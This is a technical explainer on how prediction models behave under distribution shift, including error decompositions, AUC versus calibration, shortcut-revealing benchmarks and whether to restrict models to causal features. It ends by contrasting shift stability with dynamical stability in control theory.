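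$$E_1[\ell_1(X)] - E_0[\ell_0(X)] = \underbrace{E_1[\ell_0(X)] - E_0[\ell_0(X)]}_{\text{mix of patients}} + \underbrace{E_1[\ell_1(X) - \ell_0(X)]}_{\text{changed relationship}}.$$

The split depends on the order of the steps. If the relationship changes first, while the mix is still 80/20, the error rises from 0.14 to 0.16, so the relationship accounts for 0.02 of the total rise and the mix for 0.09. One compromise is the Shapley value, which averages over all possible orders and here gives 0.035 for the relationship and 0.075 for the mix. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's loan approval rate. The method needs no outcomes from the new environment, but it can't explain a change in errors.

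The formula also requires the old error rate for every kind of patient at the new site, and the old hospital may never have seen some of them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the relationships only on a shared mix, which emphasises patients who are common at both sites. If a group's shares at the two sites are $p$ and $q$, its weight is proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. In the example, the shared mix is 68% and 32%. Moving from the old mix to the shared one adds 0.023 to the error, the changed relationship adds 0.032, and moving on to the new mix adds 0.055. The last part includes errors on patients the old hospital rarely or never saw.

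All these splits are arithmetically correct, so a reviewer should say which one they used. The splits also average over patients, which can hide differences between groups. The first group's error rate did not change, while the second group's rose by 0.10, twice the amount attributed to the changed relationship in the first split. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups with a large loss of performance, after an expert sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth finding.

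An apparent change in the relationship between inputs and outcome also depends on which inputs were recorded. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests whether changes in the mix of borrowers explain a drop in performance and attributes the rest of the drop to the model itself. That remainder could equally come from an unrecorded variable, such as job security, that worsened among borrowers with the same recorded inputs.

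Finally, the new cases may be harder to predict. A reviewer can check this by training a reference model at the new site. If the old model's error there is 0.25 and the reference model's is 0.20, the old model's error is 25% higher than necessary. If the best local model also has an error of 0.25, retraining on the same inputs won't help.

### What WhyShift found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used the three-part split to study real shifts in tabular data. Their test bed, WhyShift, has five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They compared 22 methods in over 86,000 model configurations. The table shows their seven main settings. The last column, $R^2$, measures how well a straight line predicts the configurations' accuracies in the new environment from their accuracies in the old one, from 0 (not at all) to 1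 (perfectly).

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
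| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Conditional shift was the most common main cause of large drops in accuracy. Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They attribute the drop mainly to conditional shift in 80% of these pairs in their introduction, and in 87.2% in their detailed analysis. They think missing variables are the reason. Census records don't describe a region's economy, so people whose records show the same age, job and education can earn quite different amounts in California and Puerto Rico. Strong conditional shifts are less likely with images, unless the labels are noisy, because an image usually contains most of what someone needs to label it.

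These percentages apply to large drops in performance, mostly between places. The table's one natural shift over time was mainly a change in inputs, and the shift in age is artificial because Liu and colleagues produced it by resampling Californians. They also chose the table's settings to cover a wide range of conditional shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each type is.

The main consequence for developers is that a ranking of methods under one shift may not hold under another. Under a strong conditional shift, a model may have to get worse in one environment to get better in the other. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the new environment helped a lot. To decide where to collect more data, they fitted a separate model in each environment and looked for people for whom the two models' predictions differed. For California and Puerto Rico, this group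 included college-educated people in business and education jobs.

### Why AUC and calibration respond differently

Whether a model looks stable can depend on the performance measure. Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. Its measures include AUC, sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag). Calibration is whether the predicted probabilities are right. For example, 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome.

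van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, shows that a change in patient mix affects these two properties differently, depending on the causal direction. He defines such a change as a shift in the distribution of the cause alone. Discrimination depends on $P(X \mid Y)$ and calibration on $P(Y \mid X)$, so the stable one is whichever describes the mechanism.

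In prognosis, the inputs are usually causes of a future outcome. The distribution of the inputs changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't, so the model stays calibrated while its discrimination changes. Suppose a model correctly gives half of a clinic's patients a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Its AUC is 0.74. At a clinic where only a tenth of patients have a 50% risk and the rest have a 10% risk, its AUC is 0.65, although every predicted risk is still correct.

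In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the inputs. When the disease becomes more or less common, $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, so a model keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. In van Amsterdam's simulation, a test score is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 1 in ill ones. The AUC is 0.76 however common the disease is. But a model trained where 20% of patients are ill predicts a 20% risk for a patient with a score of 0.5, while at a hospital where half the patients are ill, a patient with the same score has a 50% risk.

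A loss of calibration at a new site is therefore a reason to distrust a prognostic model, but a lower AUC alone is not. A diagnostic model will probably need recalibrating at each site, and a fall in its AUC is the warning sign. The NIH X-ray model missed nearly all edema cases at Stanford. A change in how common edema is can't alter sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so something else must also have changed, such as the images, the labels or the severity of the cases.

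If AUC and calibration both stay the same, the environments probably hardly differed, so the result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Van Amsterdam notes, however, that two changes in mix can occasionally cancel out in the AUC. The evidence is better when one measure stays the same and the other changes, because this shows that the model faced a real shift.

His theorem on calibration assumes that the model is correct for every kind of patient in the training data, and that the new site has no other kinds. A model that overstates risk only in older patients will have worse average calibration at sites where patients are older. Many real models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. For example, a diagnostic model may use age, which influences the disease, and symptoms, which result from it. Neither measure is then guaranteed to be stable.

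Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 external tests of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The relative change in AUC varied 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), as the theory predicts. However, the diagnostic results come from only 16 tests of 11 models, and the data contained no usable figures on calibration.

### When the new environment rewards the shortcut

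A test can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working in the new environment. In the blood-marker example, the averaging predictor trained at $b = 1$ has an error of 0.62 at a laboratory with $b = 0.8$, while predicting from exposure alone has an error of 1. A reviewer who tested only there would conclude that using the unstable marker is better. The averaging predictor has the larger error only at laboratories where $b$ is below 0.38 or above 2.62, so the reviewer would need to test at one of those.

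*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition. A new environment is a reliable test when its non-causal associations reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise. Many popular benchmarks instead show "accuracy on the line", where models with higher accuracy in the old environment also have higher accuracy in the new one. Some researchers took this as a sign that shortcuts do little harm in practice.

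Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is a defect in the benchmarks. They prove that it disappears when a shift meets the conditions for exposing reliance on shortcuts, and find that most of the leading datasets they checked still show it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these included datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. It illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, but testing it on images from another hospital wouldn't reveal this if those patients had also been treated.

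This changes how to interpret DomainBed's main result. If the shortcuts in its photographs and sketches mostly keep working, ordinary training should do well, and methods that discard shortcuts have little to gain. A benchmark with accuracy on the line is still a fair test for someone who expects only similar shifts. A benchmark without the line is not necessarily a good test. In WhyShift, $R^2$ was low under conditional shifts that may have come from missing variables rather than shortcuts.

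An overall line can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets in which higher accuracy in the old environment predicted lower accuracy in the new one. They found coherent subsets of this kind, some containing more than half of the test examples.

A reviewer who suspects a particular shortcut can first check whether the new environment is a useful test for it. They can train a second model on the shortcut alone, such as whether a chest tube is visible, and score it in that environment. If the second model still does well, the reviewer can't use that environment to tell whether the main model depends on the shortcut.

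Checking a model's performance in a new environment requires labels from that environment. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels are no substitute. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail on datasets where a strong misleading association defines the subgroups.

### When the data source is the shortcut

Pooling data from several hospitals can create a shortcut that the standard test misses. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies provenance shift, in which the link between the data's source and the outcome changes after training. In their example, a model detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, one of which supplied notes selected because they were likely to mention it. Once that site sends ordinary notes, the model overestimates substance abuse there, because it has learned to recognise the site's style.

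A random split can't reveal this, since the selected notes are in both halves. Holding out a whole site shows how the model does at a new site, but not what happens when the outcome becomes rarer at a familiar one. Tan and colleagues therefore resampled the data to vary the link between source and outcome. They trained models on data where the outcome occurred in 20% of cases from one source and 80% from the other, then reversed these rates in the test data. Each source still made up half the data, so half of all cases were positive. The table gives accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of source and outcome.

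| Training method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Discarding cases to remove the link between source and outcome | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Discarding data had the best average of the 18 methods compared, but when predicting mortality, the model was still wrong about more than half of the worst group. Throughout ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on the reversed data stayed far below accuracy on data like the training set, so better tuning would not have closed the gap.

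The strength of the link between source and outcome predicted accuracy after the shift, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97, but accuracy on familiar data did not. A reviewer can plot accuracy against the strength of the link to roughly estimate accuracy if one site's rate changes. The experiments covered only two sources, two outcomes and a link that always started in the same direction, so the linear pattern may not hold for a network of twenty hospitals. A simpler first check is to score a rule that uses only the source, as Zech and colleagues did on their pneumonia data. If the rule does nearly as well as the model, the pooled score is little evidence that the model has learned medically relevant patterns.

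### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have the same average error in every environment and still make different predictions for the same input. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer temperature from partly different sets of air-quality sensors, then tested them on a later period. The models had similar errors and calibration, and added noise degraded both about equally. But the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature.

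The marker example shows how this can happen. At $b = 1$, predicting severity from exposure alone and reading it directly off the marker both have a mean squared error of 1. But among patients whose true severity is 4, the exposure predictor averages 2 and the marker averages 4. Average error doesn't distinguish the exposure predictor, whose predictions for extreme cases are too close to the mean, from the marker, which is right on average at every severity but noisy.

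Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all the models that a training procedure could reasonably have produced agree on it, in every setting where the quantity means the same thing. This requirement is separate from accuracy, since models can agree and all be inaccurate, or disagree and still be useful for prediction. The evidence is limited to one dataset and two models with deliberately different inputs. But the problem matters to a hospital that replaces a model with an equally accurate one, because a patient's reading may change when the patient hasn't. Before switching, the hospital can run both models on the same recent patients and plot the difference between their readings against the true outcome.

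## Deciding whether to restrict a model to causal features

A developer who roughly knows which inputs cause the outcome has to decide whether to leave out the others. A theorem supports leaving them out if shifts can be severe enough, but in a large comparison on real data, models that used every input did better.

### The theorem about worst cases

The causal predictor provably has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor if the data include every direct cause of the outcome, the outcome's mechanism never changes, no unrecorded variable influences both the outcome and its causes, and interventions may set the inputs to any values.

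The blood-marker example shows why. Suppose someone sets exposure to $a$ and the marker to $c$. Severity is still $a + \varepsilon_Y$, but the marker no longer responds to it. A predictor $f$ then has a mean squared error of

$$E\left[(a + \varepsilon_Y - f(a,c))^2\right] = 1 + (a - f(a,c))^2.$$

This error is never below 1, and it equals 1 for every $a$ and $c$ only if $f(a,c) = a$, which uses exposure alone. A linear predictor that gives the marker any weight has an unlimited worst-case error, because the intervention can make $c$ arbitrarily large.

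The theorem compares only worst cases, so it doesn't imply that the causal predictor will be more accurate at the next hospital.

### What an adaptable agent has to know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision, and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent is told how the environment has changed and must decide well without retraining. Richens and Everitt prove that if its decisions are optimal after every change in a large set, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from those decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score, including those the agent never observes.

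The reconstruction relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the agent guesses whether a patient is ill, and 10% of patients are. The agent is then told that someone has made a randomly chosen share $q$ of all patients ill. The proportion of ill patients becomes $0.1 + 0.9q$, which passes one half at about $q = 0.44$. If the agent switches its guess from "healthy" to "ill" at that point, we can infer the original 10%. Repeating this with exposure fixed at different values shows how exposure influences illness.

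The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The set of shifts must include every local intervention on every environment variable (any change that replaces the variable's value with a function of that value) and every random mixture of these interventions. The decision must not affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer kinds of shift to reveal a less complete model.

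This result describes what an agent must know and doesn't justify discarding non-causal inputs. An agent that knows the causal model and learns the new value of $b$ would predict $(X_1 + bX_2)/(1+b^2)$, which uses the marker whenever $b$ is not zero. At $b = 2$, this prediction has an error of 0.2, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

### A test on sixteen tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared feature sets on 16 tabular classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark of natural shifts in tabular data.

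They sorted the inputs using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The "arguably causal" set also included inputs that probably affect the outcome and those where the influence may run both ways. Anti-causal inputs are effects of the outcome. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 inputs were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17 inputs, including obesity, diet and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Another six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal.

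For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, methods designed to withstand shifts, and five causal methods, including IRM. They tuned each method for 50 trials and chose its settings using only data from the training environments. They compared the best combinations of old and new accuracy that any method reached with each feature set. They also included the best results from TableShift's makers, which may have slightly favoured the full set of features. The main results cover about 42,000 models.

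| Finding | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both old and new environments, up to statistical error | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones, up to statistical error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features did little more than predict the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| All features had a significantly smaller shift gap than causal features | 7 of 16 |
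| Causal features had a smaller shift gap than all features | 1 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

Causal features had the smaller gap only in the hospital mortality task, where the causal model just predicted the most common label. More surprisingly, anti-causal features helped when the model could combine them with causes. On their own, they were no better than a constant guess in the old environment and did extremely badly in the new one in two of the five tasks.

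Methods that search for causes didn't change the result. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it, and the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from conditional independence tests, did so in 4 of 14. PC classified the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect. IRM and the other causal training methods didn't beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks that had enough training environments to use them.

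Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few sorting mistakes could explain the results. They removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception doesn't favour causal predictors either.

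The study is strong evidence against keeping only the few inputs whose causal role is certain. It is weaker evidence about the larger set, because in some tasks that set included nearly every input (39 of 40 for sepsis and 42 of 46 for hospital readmission). Nastl and Hardt question how often the theorem's conditions hold in data like these, but they point out that their results don't contradict the theorem.

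### Shifts that leave the other features useful

Non-causal features may have helped because the shifts were too mild to make them misleading. In the marker example, the marker's response would have to weaken by more than 60%, or grow more than 2.6-fold, before the developer would do better without it. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did best only when the shift was strong.

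If environments differ only in how common each combination of inputs is, the most accurate classifier based on all the inputs is the same everywhere. Even a conditional shift may leave it unchanged. For example, if the probability of illness for some type of patient falls from 0.8 to 0.6, "ill" is still the best guess.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with more inputs. A skin disease has two causes and two symptoms. Its severity is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is severity plus noise. Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the averages of both causes rise by $t$, and one symptom reads $t$ higher than before at the same severity. The table gives the mean squared error in the new population for models trained on the old one.

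| Inputs | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One cause | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The model with all four inputs has an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$. This is lower than the error of the model with only the two causes until the shift $t$ reaches $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45, which is 1.2 times the symptom's standard deviation in the old population. The model with only the two causes is never the best choice in this table, because once the shift exceeds $\sqrt{1.5}$, about 1.22, dropping only the symptom that shifted gives the lowest error.

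Mild shifts explain why extra features improve accuracy, but not why the causal predictors had larger shift gaps in seven tasks. If the causal relationship were stable and complete, adding the extra features should have widened the gap.

### Missing causes and hidden confounding

The last row of the table suggests why a causal predictor can have a large shift gap. The model in that row uses only one of the real causes. The outcome's mechanism never changes, but the model's error grows without limit because the average of the omitted cause also shifts. The model with all four inputs has lower error at every $t$. A developer could end up with the one-cause model by using invariant causal prediction, which returns only the first cause if the training environments differ only in that cause.

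Real data rarely include every cause. Only five of Nastl and Hardt's 7,491 inputs for hospital mortality were clearly causal. The effect of a cause can also vary from place to place. They give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had a much smaller effect in California.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose poverty, which nobody recorded, raises both exposure to a toxin and the severity of a disease, and some regions are poorer than others. The distributions of exposure and severity then differ between regions, as does the distribution of each given the other. Only their joint distribution given poverty stays the same.

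An input that doesn't cause the disease can help here by standing in for the hidden variable. Let poverty $U$ have mean 0 in the training data and variance 1, and let

$$X_1 = U + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + U + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad W = U + \varepsilon_W,$$

where $W$ is missed bill payments and each noise term has variance 1. A regression on exposure alone has a mean squared error of 1.5 in training, and adding missed payments reduces it to 1.33. In a region where poverty averages 3, the errors are 3.75 and 2.33. The non-causal input makes the model more stable because it carries information about what changed. Using exposure's true causal effect, which means predicting $Y = X_1$, would give an error of 11.

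In experiments on synthetic data, Reddy and colleagues also found that stand-ins for the hidden variable reduce the error. On real datasets from TableShift, they compared Nastl and Hardt's feature sets using five training methods, averaging each method's results over five random settings. The table gives the average percentage accuracy in the new environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
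|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's risk) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx (evens out risks across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did worst with the strictly causal set. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the smaller of the other two sets than with all features. The shifts also hurt performance considerably. Between the old and new environments, XGBoost lost 8.2 points with all features and 11.3 points with only the causal features.

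The evidence that hidden confounding is responsible is less solid. Reddy and colleagues infer confounding because all the distributions of inputs and outcome change between environments, but this could also happen if several mechanisms changed at once. They measure how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, and report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of eight datasets. A yes/no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, so these estimates must be too high.

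Their theory also claims too much. They argue that under hidden confounding, a model should learn relationships specific to each environment. Their formula equates the information in the model's predictions with the information the inputs give about the outcome within each environment, minus whatever is missing from the predictions. But suppose half the data come from a region where almost everyone is exposed and ill, and half from a region where almost nobody is exposed or ill. Exposure then predicts illness well overall but may reveal almost nothing about it within each region. The formula would wrongly imply that predictions based on exposure contain almost no information. The simpler claim that stand-ins for a hidden variable can improve stability doesn't depend on this formula.

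### Using causes as a guide

Some studies report gains from using causal information. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) restricts a model to variables that an algorithm identified as direct causes. It reports high accuracy after training on patients aged 75 or under and testing on older ones, but acknowledges that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones lack.

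*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses causes to guide the construction of new features, such as logarithms of inputs and products of two inputs. It first learns a causal graph from the training data and sorts the inputs into direct causes, indirect causes and others. Three reinforcement-learning agents then choose which groups to use and how to transform them. The reward favours features built from causes, but the agents can still use any group, and the system can override the graph when other features do better on validation data.

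The table compares CAFE with the original inputs and with GRFG, a feature-building system without causal guidance, on three shifts in US census data. It gives the F1-score in the old and new environments, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 to 0.688 (15.2%) | 0.812 to 0.633 (22.1%) | 0.799 to 0.737 (7.8%) |
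| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 to 0.666 (17.7%) | 0.750 to 0.392 (47.8%) | 0.804 to 0.765 (4.9%) |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 to 0.597 (13.2%) | 0.757 to 0.371 (50.9%) | 0.789 to 0.721 (8.6%) |

CAFE had the smallest drop and the best score in the new environment every time. In the first two rows it was slightly less accurate in California, so its advantage in those rows doesn't come from a better fit to the old data. However, there are only three shifts, and the results have no error bars.

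This doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because CAFE never discards the non-causal inputs and the census test didn't include a model restricted to causes. CAFE and GRFG also differ in more than causal guidance, so a test that changed only how the system grouped its inputs would be better evidence. Malarkkan and colleagues ran one on their ordinary benchmarks. Compared with random groups of the same size, causal groups improved scores by 5–12% and groups based on correlation improved them by 2–6%. Those benchmarks involved no shift in environment, so it is still unclear how much causal guidance itself contributes to stability.

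CAFE's advantage also shrank when the theorem's conditions did not hold. On a dataset with a known causal structure, its lead over GRFG was 4.3% with one true cause removed and 1.2% with three removed. CAFE kept its advantage under small and moderate changes to the outcome's own mechanism but lost it under the largest.

### Pretrained models for tables

Nastl and Hardt's comparison didn't include tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables. Given a new table's labelled rows, they predict the outcome for other rows without further training. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a version of one such model, TabPFN, that is designed for data that drift over time.

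Better prediction within an environment wouldn't remove the problem. If all the labelled rows come from a laboratory where $b = 1$, a model that fits them perfectly learns the averaging predictor, which fails at $b = -1$. A model could learn the new $b$ from some rows from the new laboratory, and a pretrained model might need only a few. We would need to repeat Nastl and Hardt's comparison with pretrained models to find out whether they do better with all features or only with causal ones.

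### When each choice makes sense

For ordinary tabular data, using all the features is the sensible starting point. The case for it is strongest when important causes are missing from the data, other features may act as proxies for them, and the developer can't name a realistic shift large enough to make those proxies misleading.

If the developer can name such a shift, removing or adjusting the affected inputs usually reduces accuracy less than removing every non-causal input. This was the best choice in the skin-disease example once the shift passed 1.22. In I-SPEC's results on intensive care patients, protecting against two chosen changes also reduced accuracy far less than protecting against all twelve.

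Restricting a model to causal features makes sense when the data include nearly all the causes of the outcome, their relationship to the outcome is stable, and the other features' relationship to it could change drastically or even reverse. Such a change might happen if people can manipulate those other features to get a better prediction. A further condition is that the developer either could not detect the resulting failure in time or cares more about worst-case than average performance.

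A developer who cares about average error can use the marker example to estimate roughly how likely a reversal must be for the causal predictor to be the better choice. Suppose $b$ changes from 1 to $-1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise stays the same. The averaging predictor's expected error is $0.5 + 3p$ and the causal predictor's is 1, so the causal predictor is better only if $p$ is greater than 1/6.

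A few labelled cases from the new environment can replace much of this guesswork. Kostin and colleagues train one model on each candidate set of inputs using the old data, then use the new cases to discard the models that perform badly. In their skin-disease simulation, with only four or eight labelled cases, the procedure favoured all four inputs under small shifts and the stable set under large ones. Under medium shifts, four cases were too few to discard the unstable models reliably, and eight worked noticeably better.

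The number of new cases needed to choose between two models provably grows in proportion to one over the difference in their risks. Large shifts are therefore the easiest to handle, since they make the bad models obvious. If the new cases can't separate two models, the difference in risk is probably small, and choosing the wrong one would probably do little harm.

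## How this differs from stability in control theory and dynamical systems

An engineer who calls a system stable usually means that it recovers from disturbances, as a heated room returns to 20°C after someone opens a window. This is dynamical stability, a property of one system's behaviour over time. Shift stability concerns whether a model holds across environments, and need not involve time. A system can have either property without the other. Both are relevant in two cases, when a learned controller steers a system and when people retrain a model on data that its own predictions have influenced.

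### What dynamical stability requires

One small system illustrates most of the definitions:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, such as the room's deviation from 20°C, and $u_t$ is an external input, such as a draught. Without input, a system that starts at $x = 0$ stays there, so 0 is an equilibrium.

An equilibrium has Lyapunov stability, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, if a system that starts close to it stays close. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives the formal version. For every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a distance $\delta > 0$ such that

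$$\|x(t_0)\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|x(t)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, $x(t) \to 0$. A pendulum without friction is only Lyapunov stable, because a small push makes it swing forever in a small arc. With friction it comes to rest, so it is asymptotically stable. In the small system, the state after $t$ steps without input is $a^t x_0$. It converges to 0 if $|a| < 1$, stays at the same distance from 0 if $|a| = 1$, and grows without bound if $|a| > 1$ and $x_0 \neq 0$.

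Engineers often prove stability without solving the equations, by finding a Lyapunov function $V$. Like energy, $V$ is lowest at the equilibrium, grows with distance from it, and falls at every step. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that a system returns to its equilibrium from any starting state if and only if such a function exists. For $a = 0.9$, $V(x) = x^2$ works because every step multiplies it by 0.81.

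Real systems also face disturbances after the start. Input-to-state stability requires a bound of the form

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|x(t_0)\|,\, t - t_0\big) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{t_0 \le \tau \le t} \|u(\tau)\|\Big),$$

which *Nash Equilibrium Seeking for General Linear Systems with Disturbance Rejection* (2021) writes out in this way. The function $\beta$ fades to zero as time passes, so the system gradually forgets where it started. The function $\gamma$ is zero when there is no input and increases with the largest input so far. In the small system with $|a| < 1$, the second term is that largest input divided by $1 - |a|$. A draught that never exceeds 1 degree per step can therefore hold the room at most 2 degrees from its target if $a = 0.5$, and at most 10 if $a = 0.9$.

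Incremental input-to-state stability compares two trajectories with each other instead of comparing one with an equilibrium. Let $x_t$ be the undisturbed trajectory and $x'_t$ one with a different start and with disturbances $\delta u_k$ to its inputs. The requirement is

$$\|x'_t - x_t\| \le \beta\big(\|x'_0 - x_0\|,\, t\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{k < t} \|\delta u_k\|\Big).$$

This is stricter, as Pfrommer and colleagues show with a system in the plane. Each step shrinks the state towards the origin and rotates it, anticlockwise in the right half of the plane and clockwise in the left. Every trajectory converges to the origin, and the system is input-to-state stable. But two nearby points below the origin, on either side of the vertical axis, rotate away from each other. If each step shrinks the state by 10% and rotates it by half a radian, two such points that start 0.001 apart at a distance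 of 1 from the origin are 1.45 apart after three steps.

All these definitions keep the system's equations fixed. Structural stability is about changing them. A system is structurally stable if every system close enough to it, in both the values and the slopes of its equations, has the same pattern of trajectories. For systems that move in steps, with $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ and a nearby alternative $g$, this means that some continuous relabelling of the states $h$, with a continuous inverse, satisfies

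$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

In continuous time, $h$ has to carry trajectories onto trajectories and keep their direction, but not their speed. The system $dx/dt = x^2$ fails. It has one equilibrium, but adding 0.01 to the right-hand side removes it and subtracting 0.01 creates two. The system $dx/dt = x$ keeps its single equilibrium under small changes of this kind, although every trajectory that starts elsewhere runs away from it. So a structurally stable system need not settle. (Peixoto's theorem describes which systems are structurally stable, and Rahman and Blackmore (2023), in *The One-dimensional Version of Peixoto's Structural Stability Theorem*, prove the simplest case using little more than calculus.)

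| Kind of stability | What changes | What has to stay put | Role of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov | The starting state | The state, near its equilibrium | The bound holds at every later time |
| Asymptotic | The starting state | The state, which also returns to equilibrium | The return may take forever |
| Input-to-state | The starting state and the inputs | The state, within a bound that depends on the inputs | The effect of the start fades |
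| Incremental input-to-state | The starting state and the inputs | The distance between two trajectories | The effect of the start fades |
| Structural | The equations, slightly | The pattern of trajectories | Direction matters, speed doesn't |
| Shift | The data distribution or a mechanism | A relationship, a parameter or a risk | None, unless the environments are periods of time |

### Neither kind implies the other

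Suppose the input $u_t$ in the small system is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of everything earlier. In an environment with $a = 0.5$, the best prediction of the next state from the current one is $0.5x_t$, and its error has variance $\sigma^2$.

In a second environment $a = 0.9$. Both systems settle, in the sense that the variance of the state levels off at $\sigma^2/(1-a^2)$. That is $1.33\sigma^2$ in the first environment and $5.26\sigma^2$ in the second. But when we use the first environment's predictor in the second, its error is

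$$x_{t+1} - 0.5x_t = 0.4x_t + u_t,$$

with variance $0.16 \times 5.26\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.84\sigma^2$. This is 84% more than the error of a predictor learned locally. Both systems are dynamically stable, and the predictive relationship is not shift-stable.

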